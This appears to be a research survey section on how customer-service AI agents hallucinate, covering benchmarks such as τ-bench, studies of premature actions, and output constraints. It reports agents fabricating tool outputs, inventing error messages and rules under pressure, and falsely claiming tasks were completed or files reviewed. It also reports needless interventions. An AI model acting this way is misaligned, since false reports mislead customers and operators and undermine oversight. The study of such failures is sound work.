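### Acting before the evidence is complete

Sometimes the agent can use its tools to find missing information instead of asking someone. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents look things up before they change anything. For example, when asked to refund a duplicate charge, the agent must first establish that the charge is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund, and how much it was. Looking up a different charge does not count, even if the amount is the same.

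Researchers built a benchmark of 656 cases in six fields, including customer service, and ran five recent models on it, each with two harnesses (the software that runs a model and passes it tool results). A program then checked each run for the required lookups, the right actions and the right order. In the simplest part of the test, the agent only judges whether a proposed action should go ahead, and most configurations got more than 90% of these cases right. When the configurations had to investigate and carry out a single action themselves, they succeeded in only 31% to 61% of cases. Three configurations faced the same cases in both forms and judged at least 95% correctly but carried out at most 52% correctly, so differences between the cases don't explain the gap.

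Most errors occurred before the agent had all the evidence. Depending on the configuration, the agent acted too early in 37% to 67% of the runs in which it acted. Once it had all the evidence, nine of the ten configurations took the right action at least 93% of the time, and the tenth did so 83% of the time. Agents therefore seem to use evidence quite well when they have it, but to be weak at deciding when they have enough. In cases where the right outcome was to investigate and then do nothing, agents also stopped before finishing the investigation in 22% to 63% of runs.

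These rates depend on which checks the benchmark's designers thought an agent should make, and the agents could not see the list of those checks. In a second experiment, which relies less on such judgements, Lin, Cao and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 cases. Three configurations, built on DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models, still took the action in roughly half of the runs. Those actions are ungrounded tool calls under the definition of hallucination for these agents.

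Surprisingly, the agents acted less often when the person making the request claimed to have checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. The number of runs with an action fell from 23, 20 and 23 out of 43 to 6, 10 and 6. The experiment does not explain why, but the claim may have drawn attention to the missing record.

### Failed tools and instructions that nobody could follow

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* tests an agent that makes the lookup but never gets a usable value from the tool. The test has 1,024 items with eight kinds of failure. The main analysis covers the 688 items where the tool should have been able to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash invented a value, passed on a bad one, or gave a false reason for withholding a value in 14.1% of cases.

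The hallucination rate was zero when the tool marked its response as an error, but 45.3% when the response was marked "ok" and the value had been blacked out. The rate was 23.3% for garbled values and 3.5% for responses that broke off before the value, so a placeholder apparently leads to more hallucinations than a value that is plainly missing.

The overall rate fell to 0.9% when a short added instruction required the model to write whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering. Instructions to check the value that gave no named way to report failure left higher rates of 4.5% and 6.5%. This suggests that the model hallucinates partly because it has no approved alternative to answering.

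Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, studied agents with no such alternative. Their work began with an incident during an early deployment test of a GPT-4o banking agent. The agent had to check a one-time password before giving out billing data, stay in character, keep its rules secret and always try to help. When a user threatened it with termination, it produced three technical error messages in a row, including memory addresses, though no such errors had occurred. It returned to normal as soon as the user offered to continue with a password.

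To reproduce this, they put GPT-4o behind a finite state machine that blocked the step the customer needed, while a second model played the customer, who grew increasingly frustrated. They then removed the agent's honest options one by one. At successive levels of pressure, the agent lost access to the data, then the ability to step out of character, to cite bank policy, and finally to take back its earlier statements.

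At the four lowest levels, where the agent still had honest options, they counted no fabrications in 360 turns. At the higher levels, the agent fabricated in six of eight 60-turn sessions. Those six sessions contained between 1 and 30 fabrications each, with the first appearing between turns 11 and 32. In one case the agent blamed a slow hand-off between the customer records and a "billing module", although its instructions mentioned only a screen with a loading symbol.

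Rodríguez and colleagues call this behaviour spontaneous, which seems too strong. The pressure levels are cumulative, and two of the early ones permit plausible explanations and hint at this kind of tactic. The finding of zero fabrications at low pressure also depends on what counts as one. At the fifth level, the agent cited "audit restrictions" that appeared nowhere in its instructions, and the study did not count this as a fabrication, although the agent plainly invented the rule. The study also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

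The sequence is still informative, because the agent used honest ways to avoid answering for as long as it had them. In compliance, one of the five bank departments tested, the agent did not fabricate at the level where it did in the other four. Its formal manner let it reply truthfully that a matter was under review or that it was not authorised to comment. An operator who forbids an agent to admit a system failure, refer the customer elsewhere or mention its rules may be removing the replies that let it avoid fabricating.

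### Reports of actions that never happened

Any of these causes can lead an agent to report falsely that it completed an action. Advani looked for such reports in 9,876 published runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with agents from eight model families. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (36%) ended with a message claiming success, 44% ended with an honest admission or a handover, and the rest were unclear. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%.

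A program assigned these labels by looking for phrases such as "has been processed" in the closing message of a failed run. Human labels matched the program's in 91.5% of a sample of 200. But a run fails if the database ends up wrong in any respect, so an agent that refunds the wrong item and accurately reports that refund could be counted among the 616. The 36% is therefore probably too high as a measure of invented actions.

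The rate was 45% of failures in the airline tasks, 47% in retail and only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently. The customer's checks may explain the low telecom rate by helping to keep reports accurate, but telecom differs from the other two in many ways, and Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis.

Other language models were poor at spotting the false claims. Advani measured how often a judge model rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one, where 50% is chance. The best of five judges reached 64%, apparently because confident closing messages misled them. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs reached about 83%.

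Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested this more cleanly by comparing each agent's report with the log of what it did. They asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files small enough to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent never opened at least one file. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The researchers had not broken any tools or put the agents under pressure. Reviewing files differs from customer service, but the result suggests that false reports are not limited to impossible tasks or older models.

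Agents also sometimes fail to report errors they can see. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of agents under pressure, describes a GLM model trying to return an Amazon order. It received authentication errors but made up tool outputs and a return number and announced success. In another task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. The perfect record for marked errors in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* came from short exchanges about a single value, so it may not carry over to longer tasks that the agent has to finish.

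### Decline over long conversations

Most benchmarks for language models supply the whole task at once, but customers reveal what they want gradually and change their minds. According to *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), Laban and colleagues found in 2025 that performance on six generation tasks, such as writing and coding, fell by an average of 39% when the details arrived over several turns. They attributed the drop to models answering too early and relying too much on earlier turns that might be wrong.

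*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of withdrawn information. If a customer asks for Friday and then switches to Saturday, a booking for Friday contradicts the conversation. Over 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the dialogues contained more outdated requests. Eight models also did worse when they had to work out the final request from a conversation than when they received it in one message.

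On a separate test, keeping a list of the requirements still in force raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. Supplying a perfect list helped more, but the models still did worse than with a single message. Losing track of the request therefore explains only part of the decline, and something about the long conversation itself also seems to hurt performance.

One possible source of hallucination is the agent's imitation of its own earlier turns. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that, as a conversation grows, models pay less attention to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which usually include the policy document) and copy the pattern of their earlier turns. If those turns contain errors, the agent may repeat them. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests this kind of harm over 100 turns by comparing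 a model that sees the full history with one that receives a verified summary of the current state.

Rodríguez and colleagues saw something similar in their banking agent. The agent used the customer's real balance when they supplied it before any fabrication, but when they supplied it after three turns of fabrication, the agent ignored it and kept blaming the system. They ran each condition only once, so the effect still needs to be confirmed.

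### From laboratory rates to rates in service

Experimenters choose how often the trigger occurs. Every task by Trinh and colleagues has at least three gaps, every tool call in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* fails, and Rodríguez and colleagues deliberately removed the honest options. Their percentages therefore describe how an agent behaves once the trigger is present. To get a rate in deployment, an operator would have to multiply them by how often the trigger occurs there. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered dishonestly about 19% of the time, averaged over the six kinds of failure that the tool did not mark as errors. If one call in a thousand failed in this way, the agent would give roughly one dishonest answer per 5,000 calls. The rate would be far higher with a badly built tool that returned blacked-out values every day.

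Complaints from users are closer to real service, but they can't show how often agents fail. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted failures that users of AI agents had reported, and 679 of the reports, or 10.3%, described an agent that misstated what it had done. Nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed successfully without interruption. The count also leaves out every misstatement that the user believed.

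## How often current agents fail with simulated customers

Tests with simulated customers measure how often whole conversations fail for any reason, whereas laboratory studies provoke one kind of error at a time. The usual tests are τ-bench and its successors. On the banking tasks in the newest version, the best agents of late 2026 still fail about half the time. The number of those failures that involve hallucination is much harder to determine, partly because scores depend mostly on what an agent does to a database and little on what it tells the customer.

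### How τ-bench runs and grades a conversation

For each task, the simulated customer's hidden script contains the customer's identity, the request and any preferences, such as which card to charge. The customer model reveals these as the conversation goes on, and the agent has to ask for whatever it can't look up. The conversation ends when the customer model signals that the matter is closed.

A program then compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. The agent may ask its questions in any order and word its replies as it likes, but it fails the task if a single item or refund is wrong. In some tasks, its messages must also contain a particular piece of information, such as a price. Yao and colleagues call a pass "necessary but not sufficient" for real success. For example, an agent that changes an order without waiting for the customer's yes breaks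 the policy, but the database ends up the same as if it had waited.

In 2024, GPT-4o, then a leading model, passed about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks and 35% at the airline tasks. Those scores are now out of date, but they help explain pass^k.

### What a low pass^k can mean

Agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^8 scores. The earlier figure of 43% assumes an agent that has a 90% chance of success on every task, with independent attempts. If an agent instead always succeeds at half of the tasks and has an 80% chance of success on the rest, its average is still 90%, but its pass^8 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁸, or about 58%. An agent that always succeeds at 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^8 of 90%.

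The first agent is the worst case. For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when every task is equally hard, and it then equals the average raised to the power *k*. Real tasks vary in difficulty. When Yao and colleagues ran an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, at least 40 times on each retail task, its success rate varied widely from task to task. GPT-4o's lowest possible pass^8 on retail tasks was 0.61⁸, or about 2%, but its measured pass^8 was about 25%.

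Some requests succeed nearly every time and others almost never, so a low pass^k does not mean that the outcome of every request is unpredictable. This helps an operator, who can send the requests that almost never succeed to a person once somebody has identified them.

### Later versions and current scores

τ²-bench, released in June 2025 according to Barres, one of its developers, added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, so the agent must sometimes talk the customer through a step instead of taking it. Current models have little room left to improve on this test. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* page, which collects scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%.

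The airline tasks have proved harder. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many model providers, had run 142 models on the τ²-bench version by November 2026, and the top score in OpenRouter's *Benchmarks* was 80.0%. OpenRouter uses the test to compare providers rather than models because even weak models do reasonably well on it.

τ³-bench, released in March 2026, added banking and voice and corrected many of the older tasks. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek et al., 2026) describes the banking part. The agent has to search 698 documents about accounts, cards, fees and procedures, instead of relying on one policy document. The documents also mention 51 tools that the agent can use only after finding them. An average task needs information from about 19 documents and takes nine or ten tool calls. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules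 for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it.

The best agent in March 2026, GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting, passed 25.5% of attempts, and the same model with reasoning switched off passed 11.6%. Search was only part of the difficulty, because the best score rose only to 39.7% when Shi and colleagues gave each model exactly the right documents. The highest pass^4, the share of tasks passed on all four attempts, was 13.4%. That configuration passed 24.7% of attempts on average, so its pass^4 would have been about 0.4% if attempts were independent and every task equally hard.

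Scores have roughly doubled since then. In a later note, Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, put the remaining headroom at about 63 percentage points, which implies a best score near 37%. By December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had scored 51.3%, Grok 4.6 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 50.5% on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. Artificial Analysis runs the test independently, so its set-up may differ from the original, but the improvement is too large for that alone to explain.

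Voice agents do worse than text agents. *τ-Voice* lets both sides speak and listen at once. According to Sierra's announcement of τ³-bench, voice agents passed 31–51% of tasks with clean audio, and 26–38% with accents, background noise, interruptions and poor connections. Text models passed about 54% without reasoning and 85% with it. Barres's claim that voice agents have closed most of the gap to non-reasoning text models holds only for the best one with clean audio.

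Most failures start when the agent mishears a name or an email address and can't identify the caller. Voice also creates its own kind of hallucination. If the connection drops part of a sentence, the agent may make up the missing words and act on them.

| Test | Best score per attempt | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, original version | 61% (GPT-4o) | 2024 (history) |
| Airline, original version | 35% (GPT-4o) | 2024 (history) |
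| Telecom, τ²-bench | 99.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) | May 2026 |
| Airline, τ²-bench | 80.0% | November 2026 |
| Banking, τ³-bench | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) | December 2026 |
| Realistic voice, τ³-bench | 38% | March 2026 |

An overall failure rate for "current agents" would therefore mean very little, because the rate is about 1% in one domain and about 49% in another. The second domain seems closer to the work of a company with a large and untidy set of rules.

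### How many failures are hallucinations

None of these scores shows whether an agent failed because it made something up or because it overlooked a step. Someone has to read the failed conversations to find out.

The largest such analysis comes from *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 580 tasks in ten domains, from airlines to basketball, and gives each simulated customer a mood, such as annoyance, anxiety or excitement. If a customer loses patience and ends the conversation, the agent fails. A language model, given the policy, the hidden script and the correct actions, looked for faults in the failed conversations of eight agents. It found at least one fault in each of 6,961 conversations.

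| Category | What it includes | Share of faults in each domain |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or extra action | Required steps left out, done in the wrong order, repeated or unnecessary | 25–36% |
| Incomplete resolution | Misread requests or tool results, stopping early | 20–29% |
| Wrong tool call | Wrong values, malformed calls | 14–27% |
| Integrity | Hallucination, self-contradiction, giving out information before the required checks | Up to 24% |
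| Policy and interaction | Policy breaches, needless questions, ignored feelings, needless handovers | 4–10% |

The most common fault was misreading the request or a tool result (15.9%), followed by acting in the wrong order (13.7%), calling a tool with wrong values (12.9%) and leaving out a required action (12.2%). Hallucination was less common than these four faults, so it made up at most about 12% of the total. Singh and colleagues define it as stating information with no basis in the policy, the instructions or the tool results. In the basketball tasks, it accounted for 10.7% of faults.

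This ceiling depends on the narrow definition. The judge would probably have classified an invented slot value, such as a booking time that nobody mentioned, as a wrong value. If every wrong value were invented, the ceiling would rise to about 25%. Counting calls to nonexistent tools and some of the misread tool results would raise it further.

There are also reasons to distrust the count. Six of the eight agents ran on small models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which make more elementary mistakes than the models most companies would use. The judge may have missed some hallucinations, since Advani found that language models are poor at spotting false reports of success. And the analysis covers only failed conversations, so it leaves out false statements agents made in conversations that succeeded.

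An earlier study shows how far the word can stretch. Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, read through GPT-4o's conversations on the original τ-bench and sorted the errors into four groups:

- User instruction hallucination: the simulated customer departs from its script, usually late in the conversation.
- Agent hallucination: the agent gives a wrong or incomplete response, for example by handling only some of the items or changing the wrong order.
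- Domain policy violation: the agent tries to exchange an office chair and a pet bed, although the order no longer has the "delivered" status that an exchange requires.
- Contextual misinterpretation: the customer wants to return an item and get a different one, and the agent processes a plain return instead of an exchange.

Much of the second group is omissions and selection errors, so this scheme would give a far higher hallucination rate than that of Singh and colleagues.

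The banking failures also suggest that invented facts are a smaller problem than other errors. Shi and colleagues had language models explain each failure and then grouped the explanations. The largest group they describe, about 23%, combines inefficient searching with unwarranted assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the best referral bonus, many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards. In another 14.5%, agents misjudged how products interact. Some recommended a savings account with a promotional bonus when another account paid more without one. About 5% of failures came from doing things in the wrong order. For example, if an agent opens a dispute before requesting a higher credit limit, the bank automatically rejects the request because a dispute is pending.

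About 4% came from trusting the customer too much. In one task, the system reports that a dispute is still under review, but the customer then claims that the bank has approved it. Many agents pay out the credit without checking. The conversation supports the payment but the tool result contradicts it, so an action can be grounded in one source and still be a hallucination when judged against another.

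Errors involving money are also hard to classify. Among the airline failures in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 for a delay when its instructions allowed $100, and Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. The refund contradicts the policy document, so it is a hallucination under the definition used here, but an analyst could just as reasonably call it a policy breach or a wrong value.

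Narrowly defined, invention therefore probably accounts for around a tenth of faults in these tests, and perhaps a quarter or more if we include invented values in tool calls. Agents mostly fail because they misunderstand the request, skip a step or choose badly among real options.

### Consistency and confidence

An operator also needs to know whether an agent fails predictably. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this using ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering. They define twelve metrics in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety (how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows). They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench's airline tasks and on a general assistant test, with five runs per task.

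The central consistency metric takes the success rate $\hat{p}_t$ on each task $t$ and averages over all $T$ tasks:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat{p}_t - 1\right)^2$$

The metric rewards consistent results, whether they are successes or failures. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. On the leaderboard in Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent with 78.5% accuracy scores 0.50, while one with 32.1% accuracy scores 0.69 because it mostly fails the same tasks every time.

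Rabanser and colleagues find that overall reliability has improved only slightly in 24 months, although the gains on τ-bench were larger than on the other test. Agents handled tool failures and changes in data format well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. This weakness matters in customer service because customers phrase the same request in different ways.

The predictability results bear most directly on hallucination. After each task, the agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded. Calibration measures how well those ratings match actual success rates, and the most reliable agent on the Princeton leaderboard scores 0.93 out of 1. Discrimination is the chance that a success gets a higher rating than a failure. The top three agents score 0.68, 0.68 and 0.52 on this measure, where 0.50 is guessing. An agent that succeeds about 80% of the time can be well calibrated but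 discriminate poorly if it reports 80% confidence after every task. The most reliable agent failed only about 22 of its 130 runs, so its discrimination score is a rough estimate. Still, an agent that can hardly tell its failures from its successes is likely to report some failed tasks as done.

To assess safety, a language model reviewed each conversation for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and policy workarounds. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The most reliable agent broke at least one rule in about 2% of conversations.

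### False statements that still earn a pass

Grading by the database catches a false report of a refund only when the task called for a refund, because only then is the missing refund an error. According to *Veritas* (2026), the reference solution changes nothing in the database in 24 of 146 airline and banking tasks, all 24 of them about airlines. If an agent in one of these tasks tells the customer "I've refunded your ticket" but does nothing, the database is still correct, and the agent passes unless the task separately checks its messages.

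None of these studies counted how often an agent says something false, such as an invented baggage rule or a wrong opening time, in a conversation that ends with the right database entry. Advani looked for false claims of success only in failed runs, so that count leaves out these errors too. Only two of the 97 banking tasks were written specifically to check whether an agent makes up an answer that the documents don't contain.

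A second grader that reads the conversation, the obvious remedy, may agree surprisingly little with a program that checks the final state. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026), a language-model judge and such a program agreed on 74% of 99 retail conversations. Because most conversations passed, about 71% agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is small, and low agreement doesn't show which grader was wrong, but it does make a pass from one poor evidence of a pass from the other.

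### Errors by the simulated customer

The simulated customer can also hallucinate. It may forget a preference, invent an order number or change its goal partway through the conversation, and the agent then fails because of the simulated customer's error.

Outright errors of this kind seem rare in recent tests. Shi and colleagues had two annotators with customer service experience read 194 banking conversations, two per task. The annotators found four in which the customer's mistake could have made success impossible. Singh and colleagues flagged 449 suspicious customer messages in their failed conversations and confirmed 124 as errors, which they put at 1.1% of failed trials. An error rate of 1% or 2% hardly matters when agents fail half the tasks, but it would matter a good deal in the telecom domain, where the best agents fail fewer than one attempt in a hundred.

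The choice of customer model affects success rates far more than the customer model's outright mistakes do. Singh and colleagues ran the same tasks with two models as the customer. With a Qwen model in that role, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 55.9% of attempts and GLM-5.3 in 51.9%. With GLM-5.2, the figures rose to 77.5% and 78.6%, reversing the agents' ranking. The tasks, tools and policies were identical, so each agent's gain of more than 20 points came from changing the customer model. Neither set of results clearly represents performance with real customers, who, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, vary more in expertise than simulated ones and write less tidily.

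### Faults in the tasks

Some agents failed because the answer key was wrong. Rabanser and colleagues credit Cuadron and colleagues (2025) with finding errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. (These are not the 24 tasks in *Veritas*.) Princeton's description of the cleaned set lists wrong passenger details, ambiguous requests and travel dates that had already passed. Some keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy document said it must not cancel. An agent could pass such a task only by breaking the policy.

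The best accuracy in Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, which keeps all 50 tasks, is 58.8%, compared with 83.1% on the 26 sound tasks. The discarded tasks may also have been harder, but no agent can both follow a policy and match an answer key that contradicts it. The faults also distort other measures, such as calibration, because an agent that solves a task and says so looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Calibration improved markedly once Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks.

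Errors can also inflate scores. Princeton withdrew one agent's results from *TAU-bench Airline* in December 2025 because the worked examples in its prompt included tasks from the test.

Sierra has since corrected many of the tasks for τ³-bench, using an audit by Amazon and fixes from users, including several from Anthropic. Airline scores from before and after these corrections are therefore not comparable, even for the same model. Newer benchmarks need checking too. Singh and colleagues checked their 580 tasks by hand before release and had to correct the reference solutions of 101.

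## Experiments on restricting what the agent can say

In tests, agents misread a request or skip a step more often than they make something up, so a restriction that only prevents fabrication will leave most failures in place. Fabrication is still worth preventing because customers usually can't detect it. Of the four main restrictions, the tightest fixes the agent's exact words, and the loosest leaves the wording free but limits which part of the task the agent can see.

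### Four restrictions, from tightest to loosest

The tightest restriction is menu selection, as in Baidu's telephone agent. People approve a list of replies in advance, the model returns the number of one, and a program sends that reply. The list can also change from turn to turn. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (Zhang, 2025) describes AnyTOD, a system in which the model first condenses the conversation into a sequence of symbols. A program that contains the dialogue policy then recommends suitable actions, and the model picks one. The model still writes the reply itself, so only its actions come from a list.

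Templates restrict the agent slightly less. People write sentences such as "[name] is at [address]", the model picks one, and a program copies in the values from the database record. In 2023, Hudeček and Dušek had models write the sentences around the placeholders themselves. They read about 20 failed dialogues for each of five models, and in 10–20% of these dialogues the model had said something ungrounded, such as offering a restaurant that was not in the database. The models also sometimes wrote out a value where a placeholder belonged. All five models are long out of date, but newer models also have to use the placeholders to benefit from them.

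In constrained decoding, software limits which tokens the model can write at each step. The limits often come from a schema, which lists the fields of a tool call and the type of value each one takes. A schema can ensure that a booking call contains a time in the right format, such as 19:00, but not that anyone has mentioned that time. If the time field is required, the model has to write a time even when the customer hasn't given one.

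The software can keep an agent from acting on invented values by permitting only values with a known origin. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), a paper on agent security, restricts tool names to those the task allows. Sensitive values, such as email recipients and calendar entries, must come from the user's instruction or from approved fields in the results of authorised tools. The software withholds an action until all the values it needs are available. A restaurant agent built this way could not send the booking call before the customer had named a time.

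The least restrictive of the four is a flow controller, a program that tracks the current step in a finite state machine and shows the model only the instructions and tools for that step. When a tool returns a result, the program determines the next step and swaps the instructions. The agent can still falsely claim that Prezzo has free parking, but it cannot call the booking tool before the conversation reaches the booking step.

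| Restriction | What the model still decides | What it can no longer do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu of approved replies | Which reply to send | Write a sentence of its own | It picks the wrong reply, or the right one is missing |
| Templates filled from the database | Which template to use, or the words around the blanks | Make up a value for a blank | It uses the wrong record or blank, or invents something in the surrounding words |
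| Constrained decoding | Anything within the permitted format or list | Write a tool name or value outside the list | It picks the wrong permitted value, or invents something in a free-text field |
| Flow controller | Its wording and tool calls within the current step | Use a tool that belongs to another step | It invents facts or values within the step, or the map itself is wrong |

Designers can combine these methods. For example, a flow controller can supply a different menu at each step, and constrained decoding can make sure the model returns a valid number from that menu.

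### Constrained decoding step by step

Before writing each token, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The software sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and renormalises the rest, which means dividing them by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as

$$P_C(s_t \mid x, R, s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid x, R, s_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t}$$

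Here $x$ is the prompt, $R$ is any reasoning the model has already written, $s_t$ is the token at step $t$, $s_{<t}$ is the answer tokens before it, and $V_C$ is the set of permitted tokens. The bracketed term is 1 for a permitted token and 0 otherwise, and $Z_t$ is the total probability the model assigned to the permitted tokens.

Suppose a customer wants a table at Prezzo on Friday evening and the search tool has returned two free times, 18:30 and 20:30. The model gives most of its probability to 19:00, which is not free. Treating each time as a single token, the software blocks 19:00, which leaves a $Z_t$ of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5:

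| Time | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| 19:00 (invented) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 18:30 | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 |
| 20:30 | 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 |

The agent can no longer offer a table that doesn't exist. It will probably offer 18:30. The customer can't tell from this offer that the model was uncertain or that the software blocked its first choice, though an engineer could see this from the low value of $Z_t$. If the customer can only come at 19:00, both of the remaining offers are wrong.

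Real models write a time in several tokens, which can distort the result further. Suppose the free times are 19:30 and 20:30, and the model gives 0.5 to 19:00, 0.1 to 19:30 and 0.4 to 20:30. If the software compared whole times, 20:30 would win with 0.8 against 0.2. But if the model writes the hour first, "19" has a probability of 0.6, and the mask allows it because 19:30 is free. The software then blocks ":00", so the 0.5 the model gave to 19:00 goes to 19:30, which ends up with 0.6. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, call this kind of masking myopic and note that exact correction is intractable for a general grammar. For a short list of times, though, the software can score each whole time.

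Constrained decoding prevents the kinds of hallucination that its constraints cover. Maninger (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, tested it on calls to web services and found no invented addresses or methods when models filled in the arguments.

*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) shows what can happen without such a list. In its test, industrial agents could write any identifier in a tool call, and they made up 31, such as "BOND-1" for a bonding station. Four caused database errors. The other 27 returned empty results, which the agents took to mean that there was no data or there were no problems. An invented identifier could thus lead to a false statement about the factory, much as a garbled name can lead an agent to deny that Prezzo exists.

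An agent restricted to a list of valid functions can still choose the wrong one. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), two small models had to choose from such a list without reasoning first. The restriction eliminated invented function names, but the smaller model still chose a wrong function in 24.5% of cases and the larger one in 9.5%. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes the worrying outcome as "wrong answer, valid schema". Such an error can be harder to catch than an invented name because the call runs normally, whereas a call to a missing function fails at once.

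### Why a list needs a "none of these" option

Nguyen and colleagues prove that constrained decoding can't lower the chance of a right answer, provided that the right answer is on the list and the prompt and reasoning stay the same. If the model gives the right answer $Y^*$ a probability of $P(Y^*)$, masking changes this to

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

where the $Z$ values are those at each of the $T$ tokens of the right answer. None of them is above 1, so the probability stays the same or rises. In the first Prezzo example, if 18:30 suits the customer, masking doubles the chance of the right answer from 0.3 to 0.6.

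The proof fails if the list leaves out the right answer. For example, if the list contains only 18:30 and 20:30 and the customer wants neither, the agent can't give the right answer, which is to say that neither time fits and ask what else would work.

The proof also measures only accuracy, so a clarifying question counts as no better than a wrong answer. Benchmarks that give no credit for admitting ignorance have the same flaw. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to asking which time the customer wants, 0.1 to the right time and 0.3 to a wrong one. If the software permits only times, the probability of the right time rises to 0.25 and that of a wrong one to 0.75. Accuracy more than doubles, but the agent gives a wrong time in three conversations out of four.

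*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) shows that forcing small models to name a tool from a fixed list can help or hurt. On one benchmark, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of correct tool choices from 49.5% to 78.1%, because the model no longer made format errors. On another, Qwen2.5-3B's "reliability" score fell from 83.6% to 60.9%. The researchers think the list probably led the model to name a tool even when none was suitable.

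The remedy is to add a "none of these" option that leads to a useful next step, such as a question or a handover to a person. A required field in a tool call needs an equivalent, such as the value "not given", and the program must refuse to send the call while the field has that value. No experiment here compares the same customer service menu with and without this option, so the evidence for it is indirect. It is consistent with the earlier finding that Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped hallucinating after failed lookups once it had a named way to report the failure.

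### Choosing an answer instead of writing one

Giving a model an alternative to answering helps only if the model uses it at the right times. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on problems such as choosing an apartment for a group when one person's preference is unknown. If the same apartment is best whatever that preference is, the model should pick it without asking. If the best apartment depends on the preference, the model should ask. If no apartment meets the group's budget and commuting limits, the model should propose the smallest permitted change to those limits. Programs that find exact solutions determine the right decision for each problem.

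In one of their experiments, three models answered 1,080 of these problems either by writing an answer in a fully specified format or by choosing from four finished answers, only one of which was fully correct. Each menu offered two actions and two interventions, meaning questions or proposed changes. The wrong interventions looked plausible. Some, for example, were questions about a preference already stated in the problem.

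| Model | Right decision when writing | Right decision when choosing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.7% | 97.6% | +2.9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6% | 96.8% | +1.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.6% | 83.4% | −7.1 points |

Choosing from the menu more than halved GPT-6 Astra's error rate. Gemini's gain is less certain, with 25 corrected decisions and 12 new errors. Claude did worse, with 29 corrected decisions and 106 new errors, a loss too large to be chance. The menu helped all three models decide whether the limits had to change. On that question, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini made no errors, and Claude got 359 of 360 right. Claude's losses came from problems with an unknown preference or an unknown goal.

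Most of Claude's new errors were needless interventions. In the 540 cases where it should have acted, it intervened 89 times when writing and 174 times when choosing from a menu. When choosing, it also missed fewer necessary interventions, 5 instead of 12. Li and colleagues do not establish the reason, but Claude may have found a ready-made question more tempting than one it had to write. An operator who adds "none of these" or "ask the customer" to a menu should therefore also count how often the agent picks it needlessly.

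The test favoured menus in one important way, because the right answer was always among the four options, so it does not show how these models behave when the right answer is missing. The problems were also single exchanges with no tools or live customer. All the wrong options were deliberate traps, whereas an ordinary customer service menu would contain many plainly irrelevant replies.

### Scoring the next action with a Markov chain

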